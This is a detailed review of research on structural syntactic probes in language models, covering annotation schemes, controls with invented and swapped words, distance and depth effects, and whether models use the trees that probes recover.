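These effects are modest, at about 5% to 20% of the average distance in the bare questions, but both effects in the second row were significant at most layers in all 13 models. The decrease in finite clauses appeared with all 20 lower verbs in 11 models and with at least 18 in the other two.

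The second row is Chen and Chin's main result. Linear distance can't explain why "he" and "ate" are closer than "him" and "eat" in the bare question, because the words in each pair are adjacent. It could explain why "him" and "eat" are further apart in "him to eat". If more structure simply meant more distance, neither effect would be negative. Chen and Chin conclude that the models encode syntactic structure beyond UD.

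### Is the tree distance really constant?

This conclusion requires the lower subject and verb to be equally far apart in all three UD trees. Chen and Chin checked this with spaCy, an automatic parser, and found that the distance was constant in 98.8% of the triples. spaCy uses its own scheme, which resembles Stanford Dependencies, but they argue that it agrees with UD on the edges that matter here.

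The Universal Dependencies guidelines contradict this for infinitival clauses. In "We expect them to change their minds", they attach both "them" and "change" to "expect", so the two words are two edges apart instead of one. They treat "I consider him a fool" the same way, attaching both "him" and "fool" to "consider". By analogy, "him" and "eat" might both depend on "see" in the bare question. The table compares Chen and Chin's intended distances with those that follow from the guidelines.

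| Lower clause | Subject–verb, intended | Subject–verb, guidelines | "What"–subject, intended | "What"–subject, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see him eat | 1 | 2, if like "consider him a fool" | 2 | 3, if like "consider him a fool" |
| expect him to eat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| think he ate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the English Web Treebank follows the guidelines, the probe's training target makes the subject–verb distance shorter in finite clauses than in infinitival ones. If the bare clause also has a distance of two, the finite distance is shorter than the bare one under UD as well. The extra word "to" could then make the infinitival distance slightly longer than the bare one, because structural probes are sensitive to linear distance. Together, these effects would produce Chen and Chin's result without any structure beyond UD. The measured differences are much smaller than one edge, but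 an imperfect probe might recover only part of the difference in the target.

Chen and Chin acknowledge that some analyses attach "him" to the main verb, but reply that their method only needs the distance to be the same in all three questions. Under the guidelines, the distance differs, and the spaCy check can't detect this because it uses a different scheme.

The distance between "what" and the lower subject is better evidence because the probes' predictions go in the opposite direction from the UD target. Under the UD guidelines, this distance is shorter in the finite question than in the infinitival one, but the probes predicted a longer distance in the finite question for all 13 models. Errors in reproducing UD distances could still contribute to this result.

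The spaCy check was less successful for this pair, because the distance was constant in only 79.4% of the triples. In the others, the parser gave the infinitival question a shorter path than the finite one. Chen and Chin consider this harmless because it works against their prediction that the infinitival distance is longer than the bare one. However, it favours their other prediction, that the finite distance is longer than the infinitival one. The comparison between finite and bare questions does not have this problem.

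Kennedy's raising and control sentences are also safer in this respect. The subject and the lower verb depend on the main verb in both constructions, and Kennedy notes that even an extended version of UD doesn't distinguish raising from control.

### Pronouns, tense and word order

In a decoder model, "what" has the same vector in all three questions, because the words that differ come later. Any change in its distance to the lower subject therefore comes from the vector for "him" or "he". The model computes that vector before it reaches the lower verb, so the vector can reflect the type of the lower clause only as a prediction from the words so far. Up to the pronoun, the bare and infinitival questions differ only in their main verb, while the finite question also has a different form of the pronoun.

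A provisional dependency tree could then explain the longer distance in finite questions without phases, though this is speculative. After "What did she see him", both "what" and "him" could be dependents of "see", two edges apart. After "What did she think he", the pronoun must be the subject of a new clause. If "what" is still attached to "think", it is three edges from "he", because the path runs through "think" and the new clause's expected verb.

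The form of the pronoun may matter too. Three of Chen and Chin's seven lower subjects, such as "the student", are the same in all three questions. Analysing these three subjects separately would show whether the effects depend on the difference between "him" and "he".

Chen and Chin acknowledge that tense and agreement may also cause the short subject–verb distance in finite clauses. "He" directly before a tensed verb is almost certainly that verb's subject, and a probe could learn from its training trees that such pairs are one edge apart. "Him" before "eat" is a less reliable cue, because "him" is usually an object.

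They also ran a control to rule out the main verb's meaning as the cause, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", which have the same main verb. The subject–verb distance was longer in the infinitival question in all 13 models, with a median difference of 0.19 to 0.39, so the choice of main verb can't be the whole explanation. But the questions still differ in the pronoun, the tense and the word "to", and the distance is also longer in the infinitival question under the UD guidelines.

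The control doesn't fully reproduce the main result. In four of the 13 models, the finite distance was slightly longer, rather than shorter, than the distance in bare questions, which still had verbs such as "see". Chen and Chin attribute this to "expect" being a less typical verb for a finite clause. The difference between finite and infinitival clauses is more robust than the finding that they differ from the bare clause in opposite directions.

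### Swapping the main verb inside the model

To separate the main verb's influence from the words that follow it, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on one question, such as "What did she think he ate?", and store its vector for "think" at an early layer.
2. Run it on "What did she expect him to eat?", but replace the vector for "expect" with the stored one.
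3. Measure the two distances in later layers and compare them with those from the same question without the replacement.

They also did the reverse, inserting an infinitival verb into a finite question. If the model uses the main verb to determine what kind of clause follows, a finite verb should increase the distance from "what" to the subject and decrease the distance from the subject to the lower verb. An infinitival verb should have the opposite effects. The table shows how many of the 13 models shifted as predicted.

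| Inserted verb | "What" and lower subject | Lower subject and lower verb |
|---|---|---|
| Finite verb into infinitival question | longer in 11 | shorter in 10 |
| Infinitival verb into finite question | shorter in 11 | longer in 13 |

All four shifts had the predicted sign in eight of the 13 models. If each sign were an independent coin toss, we would expect this in fewer than one model. Most shifts were between 0.2 and 0.6. Replacing the verb with another of the same type had smaller effects, with no consistent sign. We should interpret the sizes with some caution, because each is the largest significant shift within a band of up to three layers, and the sign could differ elsewhere in the band.

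The words in the patched question don't change, so the shifts can't come from the length of the clause, the word "to", the form of the pronoun or agreement. The patch therefore shows that the main verb's vector influences both distances, but not that the main verb causes all of the original difference between questions. Tense or the pronoun could also contribute, and Chen and Chin overstate the result when they say that the patch rules this out.

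The UD explanation of the subject–verb distance is also consistent with the patching result. Under the UD guidelines, the main verb helps determine where the pronoun attaches. After "expect", the pronoun is likely to be an object, two edges from the next verb. After "think", it is likely to be the next verb's subject, one edge away. Swapping the verbs should therefore shift the subject–verb distance in the direction Chen and Chin observed. This still doesn't explain the shifts in the distance from "what".

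The patch may also have had an effect because it made the question less grammatical. Its effect was strongest at layer 1, where the verb's vector probably still contains mostly information about the word itself, so the patch may be similar to giving the model "What did she think him to eat?", which is barely acceptable English. Swaps within a type mostly avoid this mismatch, so they don't control for it. A better control would make the question equally odd without changing the number of phases.

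### How much does phase theory explain?

Counting phase boundaries does not predict the shorter subject–verb distance in finite clauses. In Chen and Chin's analysis, a boundary separates the lower subject from the verb in infinitival and finite clauses but not in bare clauses, so the distance should be longer in the first two.

To explain the decrease, they also assume phase-internal cohesion, meaning that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors. A finite clause is a phase that contains both the subject and the verb, while an infinitival clause is not a phase. For this explanation to work, the cohesion from the larger phase has to outweigh the effect of the boundary inside it.

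Phase theory doesn't predict which effect should be stronger, and it describes how grammar builds sentences, not how a network arranges vectors. If the finite distance had been longer than the bare one, the same account could have explained that too, with the boundary outweighing the cohesion. The result therefore supports phase theory only weakly. Chen and Chin call cohesion "one possible account" and treat the opposite signs as their firm finding.

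A further difficulty is that their analysis gives the infinitival verbs two different structures. After "expect", "him" is the subject of the lower clause. After "want", "allow" and "need", it is the object of the main verb, and the lower clause has a silent subject. They state the cohesion mechanism only for "expect", but the infinitival distance increased by similar amounts for both groups of verbs in all 13 models. They take this as a reason to analyse the verbs together. The increase could also come from something the groups share, such as the word "to" or the pronoun's attachment to the main verb in UD.

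### The missing controls

Neither Kennedy's study of raising and control nor Chen and Chin's study reports results for an untrained network. Because both studies compare distances under the same probe, they need an untrained network's distances for the test sentences but not its UUAS. Random layers also produce different vectors for "him to eat" and "he ate", and a probe trained on UD trees could turn these differences into different distances. If random layers on trained embeddings gave the same pattern of distances, the pattern would not be evidence that the network learned about clause size or phases in training.

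Comparison with an untrained network would not show whether the UD target causes the subject–verb result, since a trained network may encode UD distances better. To test this, researchers could train a second probe on trees in which "him" depends on "eat" in both the bare and the infinitival questions, as in the parser's scheme. The subject–verb distance would then be one edge in all three questions. If the probe still found the shortest distance in the finite question and the longest in the infinitival one, the difference between one and two edges in UD could not explain the result.

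## Does the probe read syntax, or word meaning and word order?

"The dog chased the cat" contains several clues to its parse tree. The grammar makes "dog" the subject, but a reader could also guess this from what dogs tend to do to cats, or from the position of "dog" right before the verb. These clues usually agree in ordinary text, so a probe trained on it may depend on any mixture of them. Researchers have tried to separate them by removing the meaning from test sentences, moving related words further apart, and probing a model trained on scrambled text.

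### Sentences with invented words

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* replaces many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with invented words that look English. Each invented word matches the grammatical form of the original, and the function words stay the same. "The dog chases the cat from the room" might become "The strenk throgs the plimp from the glay", with the same annotated tree. The probes learned from normal sentences, because there were too few invented words for a whole training set. The paper argues that a probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

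They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two probes. They scored the usual structural probe by distance correlation, and a second probe, which used the parser's loss from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, by UUAS.

Both probes did worse on the invented words with all three models. For the probe trained with the parser's loss, UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of static word vectors with position codes, so its vectors contained information about the tree beyond each word's identity and position.

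The structural probe's results were less favourable. One of its baselines is a majority tree, which joins the positions that most often share an edge in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the linear chain's 0.584.

The percentages make the change look larger than it is. The majority tree ignores the words, so its score is the same on both test sets, and the 53% drop in BERT's lead corresponds to a fall of only 0.041 in BERT's correlation. It is more surprising that the original lead was only 0.078, because one fixed tree per sentence length then comes close to BERT's distance correlation on normal text.

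Part of the drop comes from ambiguity that grammar alone can't resolve. Nobody can tell whether "from the glay" describes the throgging or the plimp. The annotator decided by reading the original words, so even a perfect parser would get some of these edges wrong without them. Requiring equal performance on both test sets is therefore too strict.

Tokenisation may also explain some of the drop. When a model splits a word into pieces, the researchers use only the first piece's vector. Models probably split invented words more often than real ones, because their vocabularies come from real text. BERT's vector for the first piece can still reflect the word's ending, but GPT-2's can't, because the ending comes later. With GPT-2, the probe therefore might not detect the "-s" in "throgs".

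The researchers accept that the weakness may lie in the probes, and they do not conclude that the models lack syntax. They also warn against reading too much into high scores, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, some far more common than others. Giving each edge a direction and one of 36 labels raises the number to over a billion.

### Real words in unlikely combinations

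Arps and colleagues made nonsense sentences out of real words. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the treebank in the same syntactic context, with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, "Talked to Craig and the Court today" became "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday". They also used rules specific to each language to fix details such as the choice between "a" and "an".

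In a small evaluation, annotators judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, 73% of the German ones and 87% of the French ones. The figures for an older method, which matches only part of speech and word form, were 36%, 10% and 0%.

The probe was DepProbe, which predicts directed and labelled trees. It was again trained on normal sentences. The table gives the drop in UAS on the swapped sentences for mBERT and for mGPT, a multilingual decoder. The last column compares mBERT with a copy whose weights are all random.

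| Language | mBERT, points lost | mGPT, points lost | mBERT's lead over the random network, normal → swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 7.3 | 12.6 | 24.2 → 20.0 |
| English | 3.8 | 5.5 | 36.4 → 35.5 |
| French | 4.4 | 6.2 | 36.2 → 34.9 |
| German | 3.4 | 6.8 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| Russian | 3.2 | 5.4 | 39.3 → 38.4 |

The random network never learned what any word means, but its score still fell by between 2.3 and 5.2 points. Its probe must have learned patterns specific to particular words from the training trees, and these patterns were less useful on the swapped sentences. Outside Arabic, mBERT's lead over the random network changed by less than two points. The comparison slightly favors the random network because a low score can't fall as far, but most of what mBERT's training adds to the score remains when the word combinations no longer make sense.

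mGPT lost more than mBERT in every language. Arps and colleagues attribute this to one-sided context, since a decoder has less of the sentence available to make up for an unexpected word. Their two English-only models don't show the same difference in UAS, however. RoBERTa and GPT-2 both lost 3.6 points.

### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests found losses of 15.4 points and about 4 points, which suggest quite different answers to the same question. The losses are not directly comparable, because one comes from undirected trees and larger models and the other from directed trees and smaller models. The tests also remove different information.

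Arps and colleagues' swaps leave much of each sentence intact. In English, they changed 38% of all tokens, including 59% of the verbs and over 80% of the other content words. More importantly, a replacement verb still behaves like the original. If the original has an object, the replacement also has one somewhere else in the treebank, and the model has probably seen it with objects many times. A made-up verb like "throgs" doesn't show whether it takes an object, a whole clause or nothing.

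Arps and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating the test with replacements that matched only in part of speech. The loss in UAS rose from 3.8 to 8.2 points in English and from 3.4 to 4.7 in German. So the probes depend little on whether the words in a sentence make sense together, and rather more on whether the model has learned how each word is used. Linguists could classify the second kind of knowledge as meaning or as syntax, though they usually consider it a fact about grammar that "devour" needs an object.

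### Longer and deeper edges

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* examines which edges a probe misses. The researchers trained structural and polar probes on UD trees from the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They then checked how often the probes found an annotated edge, depending on three properties:

- the linear distance between the two words
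- the depth of the head in the tree
- the surprisal of each word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it in context

The probe's accuracy fell as edges got longer and as they got deeper, but surprisal made little or no difference. Longer edges may differ from shorter ones in depth too, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict from all these properties whether the probe would find an edge. Length and depth again mattered most.

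The surprisal result is consistent with the result of the swapped-word test. The model can still represent how a known word behaves when that word is unlikely in context. Together, the two results suggest that a short, strange sentence is easier for a structural probe than a long, sensible one.

Natural text offers little control over what else changes with distance, so the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences from templates and scored the edge between subject and verb. Four kinds of sentence separate the factors:

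| Sentence type | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs as filler | "The mouse quickly and silently moves" | Distance, with no extra nouns |
| Prepositional phrases | "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves" | Distance, with extra nouns |
| Centre-embedding | "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" | Distance and depth, in opposite directions |
| Right-branching | "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" | Depth, with each subject next to its verb |

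In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three positions lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. The adverbs add no other candidate for the subject, so confusion between nouns can't explain the drop. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. The researchers suggest that the polar probe depends less on surface cues because it learns labels and directions as well as distances.

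Right-branching sentences show the effect of depth, because the distance between subject and verb stays the same. Accuracy fell in the deeper clauses but recovered somewhat in the last one. The researchers compare this with human memory for lists, where the first and last items are easiest to recall. A simpler explanation is that no further clause follows the last verb, so the probe has fewer words to confuse with that verb.

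In centre-embedded sentences, the deepest subject and verb are the closest together. In the example, "fox" and "protects" are the deepest pair and are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are at the top of the tree and nine positions apart. The probes recovered the inner pairs more accurately than the outer ones, so distance affected accuracy more than depth did. People also struggle with several levels of centre-embedding, so some of these errors may come from the models rather than the probe.

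The models' original vectors did as well as the probes on the innermost pair, probably because neighbouring words already have similar vectors.

### The wrong noun next to the verb

An attractor is a noun that stands between the subject and its verb and could be mistaken for the subject, such as "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves". On sentences with a single attractor, the polar probe produced more incorrect trees than correct ones. It tended to join the verb to both nouns. A tree can't contain a loop, so if "moves" has edges to both "mouse" and "cat", the correct edge between "mouse" and "cat" must be missing. The edge between the preposition and its noun was often missing too.

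Agreement, as well as nearness, affects these errors. The probe did better on sentences such as "The mouse by the cats moves", where the attractor is plural and so doesn't agree with the verb, than on sentences where both nouns agree with it. The vectors must therefore contain some information about agreement, which is a grammatical cue. The probe also made more errors when the researchers changed the verb to the wrong form. People also tend to make agreement errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, but the researchers call the resemblance superficial because people rarely misread a sentence this simple.

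With BERT-large, the attractor errors were somewhat less frequent than with the decoders, whose vector for "mouse" can't reflect the verb.

The researchers offer three possible reasons why the probe depends on distance. Most edges in its training data join neighbouring words, the models may encode syntax in a way that no linear map can extract, and the models may sometimes fail to encode the correct structure at all. The adverb and attractor tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a probe can score well on average and still often fail on one of the most basic relations in grammar.

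### Scoring each relation separately

Vigneaux and colleagues broke UUAS down by edge label, calculating the share of edges that a structural probe recovers for each of the 42 relations in the Penn Treebank's Stanford Dependencies. They probed BERT-base, two newer encoders (DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT) and two decoders (GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J).

Overall UUAS ranged from 76.2 to 81.5, with BERT-base highest. GPT-J, a decoder, reached 78.3 with the treebank and scheme used in 2019, about three points below BERT-base. Chen and Chin's decoders scored much lower on the English Web Treebank, so the treebank, the scheme or the set-up probably accounts for much of the difference.

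The probe's performance varied far more across individual relations than across models. It did best on fixed expressions such as "as well as", on passive auxiliaries, and on words like "there" in "there is". It did worst on adverbial clauses, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency doesn't explain these differences, since the development set contains about as many adverbial clauses (293) as passive auxiliaries (286).

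However, nine out of ten passive auxiliaries are within two positions of their verb, while it takes a range of 17 positions to cover the same share of adverbial clauses. For most relations, accuracy falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of distance, so going from one position to two lowers accuracy about as much as going from four to eight. The exception is clausal complements, as in "I think he needs cookies", which can be as long as adverbial clauses, but the probe finds the long ones almost as often as the short ones. This may be because a verb like "think" creates an expectation of a clause that lasts until the clause arrives.

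To explain the differences between relations, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression with three predictors. For BERT-base, the predicted share of recovered edges is

1.045 − 0.252 M + 0.163 S − 0.082 H

For each relation, M is the mean of the logarithm of its edges' linear distance, S is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and H is the diversity of its heads. The three predictors account for 73.6% of the variance between relations.

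If a relation always joins neighbouring words and has a head diversity of 3, M and S are both zero, and the formula predicts that the probe finds 80% of its edges. If the same relation always spanned four positions, M would be 1.39 (using natural logarithms) and the prediction would fall to 45%. S has a positive coefficient because, for a given mean, a wider spread usually means more very short edges, which are easy to find.

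Head diversity measures how varied the words in the head position are, with less weight on differences between similar words:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words' static vectors, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with a similarity of 0, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is 0.15 bits, almost as low as for a single head. Each additional bit lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

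Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction. If a model represented "object of" as one abstract relation, it shouldn't matter whether the verbs are alike. But relations with varied heads may also be harder for any parser. An auxiliary has to attach to a verb, while a preposition can attach to a verb, a noun or an adjective, so the preposition usually has more possible heads in a sentence. Head diversity may partly measure this ambiguity. A regression on 42 relations can't separate the two explanations.

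All three effects had the same signs in the other four models, and the predictors explained between 61% and 75% of the variance. The effects are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network, but they could still come from the trees or the probe, which were the same kind for every model.

Vigneaux and colleagues also found that the probe recovered long edges better from later layers. They see this as support for the bottom-up account of Someya and colleagues, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that BERT connects nearby words first.

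### A model trained on shuffled sentences

To test whether these effects depend on what a model learns from word order, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a RoBERTa model trained only on shuffled sentences. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) had trained this model on books and Wikipedia, shuffling each sentence so that no word kept its position. When they fine-tuned it on normal text for language-understanding tasks, its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points lower than that of a model trained on normal sentences. Sinha and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

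The structural probe scored 9.3 UUAS on the shuffled model, compared with 81.5 on BERT-base. On the shuffled model, its accuracy hardly changed with distance, and the three predictors explained only 19.5% of the variance between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the effects in the other models do not come from the scoring method or the treebank.

The score of 9.3 is too low to support that conclusion. A tree over n words has n − 1 edges out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree contains any given edge with probability 2/n. That is 10% for a 20-word sentence, which is about the typical length in the *Wall Street Journal*. The probe therefore did no better than chance. In the 2019 experiment, ELMo's context-free embeddings, which contained no word order, reached 26.8 with the same scheme and treebank. The shuffled model should at least have matched them, because it had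 learned a lot about individual words.

The model trained on shuffled text had also learned something about position. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, used linear probes to predict each word's position in normal sentences from the model's vectors. The probes explained 60% of the variance in position, compared with 68% for the RoBERTa trained on normal text and 3% for one without position codes. Part of the reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. The model could still learn from these pieces what it means for two tokens to be neighbours. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

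Sinha and colleagues report that models trained on shuffled text do surprisingly well on some trained syntactic probes. Ravishankar and colleagues say that in Sinha and colleagues' dependency tests, the models whose training text kept groups of two to four words intact scored only slightly below the normal model, while the fully shuffled model scored lowest. They suspect that such models do about as well as the normal one on edges between neighbouring words but worse on longer edges. These tests used different probes from those of Vigneaux and colleagues, so the results need not match. Still, a score at chance level suggests a problem with the set-up, or vectors on which this probe trains badly, rather than merely an absence of syntax.

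Whatever the cause, a probe with accuracy near zero can't show an effect of distance, because its accuracy can't fall much further. The linear chain would be a more useful comparison, because it shows the strongest possible effect of distance. The chain's scores for each relation, together with an untrained network's, would show how much of the 73.6% reflects word order alone.

### Unequal effects on different targets

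None of these experiments compares annotation schemes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* uses only UD, and Vigneaux and colleagues use only Stanford Dependencies. But if probes miss long and deep edges, they will score higher on some schemes than on others, regardless of what the model has learned.

SUD has shorter edges than UD but taller trees, and these two differences affect the score in opposite directions. In the English Web Treebank, the average edge is only 6% shorter in SUD, while the average tree is 47% taller. So even if distance matters more than depth for a single edge, the difference in depth may affect the total score more, which would fit UD's small lead in the 2020 comparison.

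Whether a probe's handling of a preposition counts as an error can depend on the parsing scheme. In "The mouse by the cat moves", UD attaches "by" to "cat", two positions away, while SUD attaches "by" to "mouse" and "cat" to "by". A probe that joins "by" to "mouse" merely because they are adjacent is marked wrong under UD but right under SUD.

The published results are consistent with this. UD, SUD and Stanford Dependencies all include an edge between a preposition and its noun. Under UD, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that this edge is surprisingly hard to recover. Stanford Dependencies, like SUD, attaches the preposition to the word before the phrase. Under that scheme, Vigneaux and colleagues found the preposition-noun edge about as easy to recover as the edge between a verb and its object. The two studies also used different models and texts, so the scheme is only one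 possible reason for the difference.

The prediction from head diversity is less clear. In UD, the head of an auxiliary is a main verb, and English has thousands of main verbs. In SUD, the auxiliary is the head, and English has only a handful of auxiliaries, so head diversity falls sharply. If applied directly to SUD, the regression would predict a higher score. But the structural probe ignores the direction of edges, so calling the auxiliary the head can't make its edge to the verb easier to find. Head diversity must therefore stand for something that doesn't depend on which word is labeled the head, such as how many words in the sentence could plausibly fill the more varied end of the edge. If so, a regression on SUD trees for the same sentences should show an effect of the dependents' diversity for auxiliaries and prepositions.

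## Does the model use the tree that the probe finds?

A structural probe can recover a tree that the model does not use to make its predictions. To test whether the model uses the tree, researchers have compared probe scores with grammatical behaviour across models and found almost no relationship. They have also edited the vectors inside BERT and GPT-2, which changed some predictions, but the edits worked best through probes more flexible than Hewitt and Manning's linear map.

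### How information can go unused

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, divide a model at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point turn the sentence into vectors, and the remaining layers turn the vectors into a prediction. The probe and the remaining layers may use different features of the vectors.

A probe can find a tree that the model doesn't use. Suppose a word's vector has three numbers, the later layers use only the first two, and the third equals the word's depth in the tree. A depth probe would score perfectly, but changing the third number would have no effect on the output. Random networks are an extreme case, since a probe recovers many edges from their vectors even though their predictions are useless.

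Lu and colleagues compared the accuracy of a linear classifier with that of trained models' own answers on the same sentences. With verbs like "promise", where the nearer name is the wrong answer, the smallest Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions answered 25% of questions correctly, while the classifier scored 90%. The 14-billion-parameter version chose the right paraphrase 58% of the time, against 100% for the classifier. The test had only 24 sentences of this type, and the classifier's score is somewhat optimistic because it is the best over all layers and several combinations of words. The classifier also identifies a single relation, not a whole tree.

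### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with higher probe scores are better at grammar. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena.

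The 32 models comprised 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders. Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on each: the structural probe, the orthogonal version by Limisiewicz and Mareček, and a probe that picks each word's head. The training trees were UD analyses of the Penn Treebank by an automatic parser. They then applied each probe to BLiMP's acceptable sentences and fitted

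y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

where y is a model's BLiMP accuracy and x is its probe score. A slope β₁ of 0.1 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher tends to be 1 point more accurate on BLiMP.

Good vectors might raise both scores even if syntax doesn't connect them. The researchers therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of static word vectors. The table gives slopes, with p-values in brackets. The p-values for single phenomena are corrected for testing 13 of them.

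| Part of BLiMP | Structural | Orthogonal | Head-word | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.000 (0.998) | 0.127 (0.165) |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 (0.019) | 0.173 (0.002) | 0.102 (1.0) | 0.025 (1.0) |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) | −0.343 (0.178) |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.100 (1.0) | −0.125 (1.0) | −0.193 (1.0) |
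| Irregular forms | −0.046 (1.0) | −0.093 (1.0) | −0.120 (1.0) | 0.287 (0.009) |

(Filler-gap dependencies link a word like "what" to the place in the sentence where its object is missing.)

None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark, and the structural probe explained only about 5% of the variance. The only phenomenon with a significant result was anaphor agreement, the choice between words like "herself" and "themselves". There, the structural probe explained 27% of the variance and the orthogonal probe 36%.

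Agarwal and colleagues consider this result likely spurious, because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well, explaining 30% of the variance. But the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and when they added it to the regression for anaphor agreement, the structural probe's slope was still 0.168 (p = 0.040). The control result therefore doesn't account for the anaphor result. It does show that a probe without a syntactic target can predict performance on a grammatical test, so a significant result on one phenomenon is weak evidence that syntax is the reason.

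They also checked individual sentences in four difficult sets of pairs to see whether the structural probe found the edge that should decide the answer, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, for most models, 40% to 60% of cases had the probe finding the edge and the model getting the pair wrong, or the reverse. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. For example, if the probe finds 90% of the edges and the model gets 60% of the pairs right, the two outcomes must disagree at least 30% of the time, and they would disagree 42% of the time if they were unrelated.

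### What a missing correlation can show

The regressions rule out a strong relationship between overall scores, but not a moderate one. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope on all of BLiMP runs from about −0.03 to 0.30. At the upper end, a 10-point difference in UUAS would correspond to a 3-point difference in accuracy. Some individual phenomena had steeper slopes that were not significant, such as 0.48 for island effects (restrictions on where a word like "what" can move from).

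Most of the models also score well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict. Differences between encoders and decoders may also hide a relationship between probe scores and BLiMP scores. Decoders use only the preceding words, which affects their probe scores, and the researchers had to calculate sentence probabilities differently for encoders.

BLiMP accuracy isn't a pure measure of grammar either, because a sentence's probability also depends on how plausible it is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe for grammaticality can be more accurate than the model's probabilities on minimal pairs like BLiMP's, and that the probabilities are more sensitive to plausibility than the probe is.

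The test of single edges has a timing problem for agreement in decoders. A decoder's probability for "aggravate" depends only on the vectors of the words before it. The probe needs the vector of "aggravate" itself to join the verb to "prints", and the model computes that vector too late to affect the verb's probability. The model therefore could not have used this edge to predict the verb. The problem is less serious for filler-gap pairs, because the model can use the edge between "what" and the verb to predict the words after the verb.

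The choice of UD affected this test because UD has no edge between a subject and an auxiliary that agrees with it. Agarwal and colleagues had to discard pairs without an edge between the subject and the agreeing verb, which left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets. SUD trees would contain this edge in many of the discarded pairs.

More fundamentally, comparing models doesn't explain how any one of them works. Every model could use a parse tree to choose the verb while the models' BLiMP scores differed for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. The lack of a correlation therefore doesn't rule out a causal role for the tree, although Agarwal and colleagues write that without one there is nothing to investigate further for causality. A strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the models use the tree either, since better training could improve the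 probe and BLiMP scores separately.

### Editing BERT's vectors towards another parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy tested for use directly, with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the boy and the dog were both falling, the missing word is "were". If the second clause is only about the dog, it is "was". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run BERT on the sentence up to a chosen layer and store the vectors.
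2. Choose one of the two parse trees and compute the probe's loss for that tree.
3. Change the vectors by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the probe's weights fixed.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited vectors and compare the predictions for the missing word.

For a linear distance probe, the gradient of the predicted squared distance between words i and j with respect to hᵢ is

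2BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The edit therefore moves the two words closer together or further apart only along directions that B doesn't discard. The researchers used linear distance and depth probes, as well as non-linear distance probes with two or three layers. They trained all the probes on 5,000 Penn Treebank sentences.

With the three-layer distance probe, editing towards the joint-subject parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers 6 to 14 and some others. From layer 4 to layer 21, these edits raised it more than edits towards the other parse did. In sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", edits with the same probe favoured either a pronoun like "she" or an adverb like "suddenly", depending on the target parse. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts. The linear distance probe had weaker effects than the non-linear ones, and the depth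 probe had no consistent effect.

General damage to the vectors can't easily explain why the two parses pushed the prediction in different directions. In the sentence about the boy and the dog, an edit towards a joint subject might also have made the vectors look more plural, so that BERT responded to number rather than the tree. The choice between an adverb and a pronoun doesn't have this problem.

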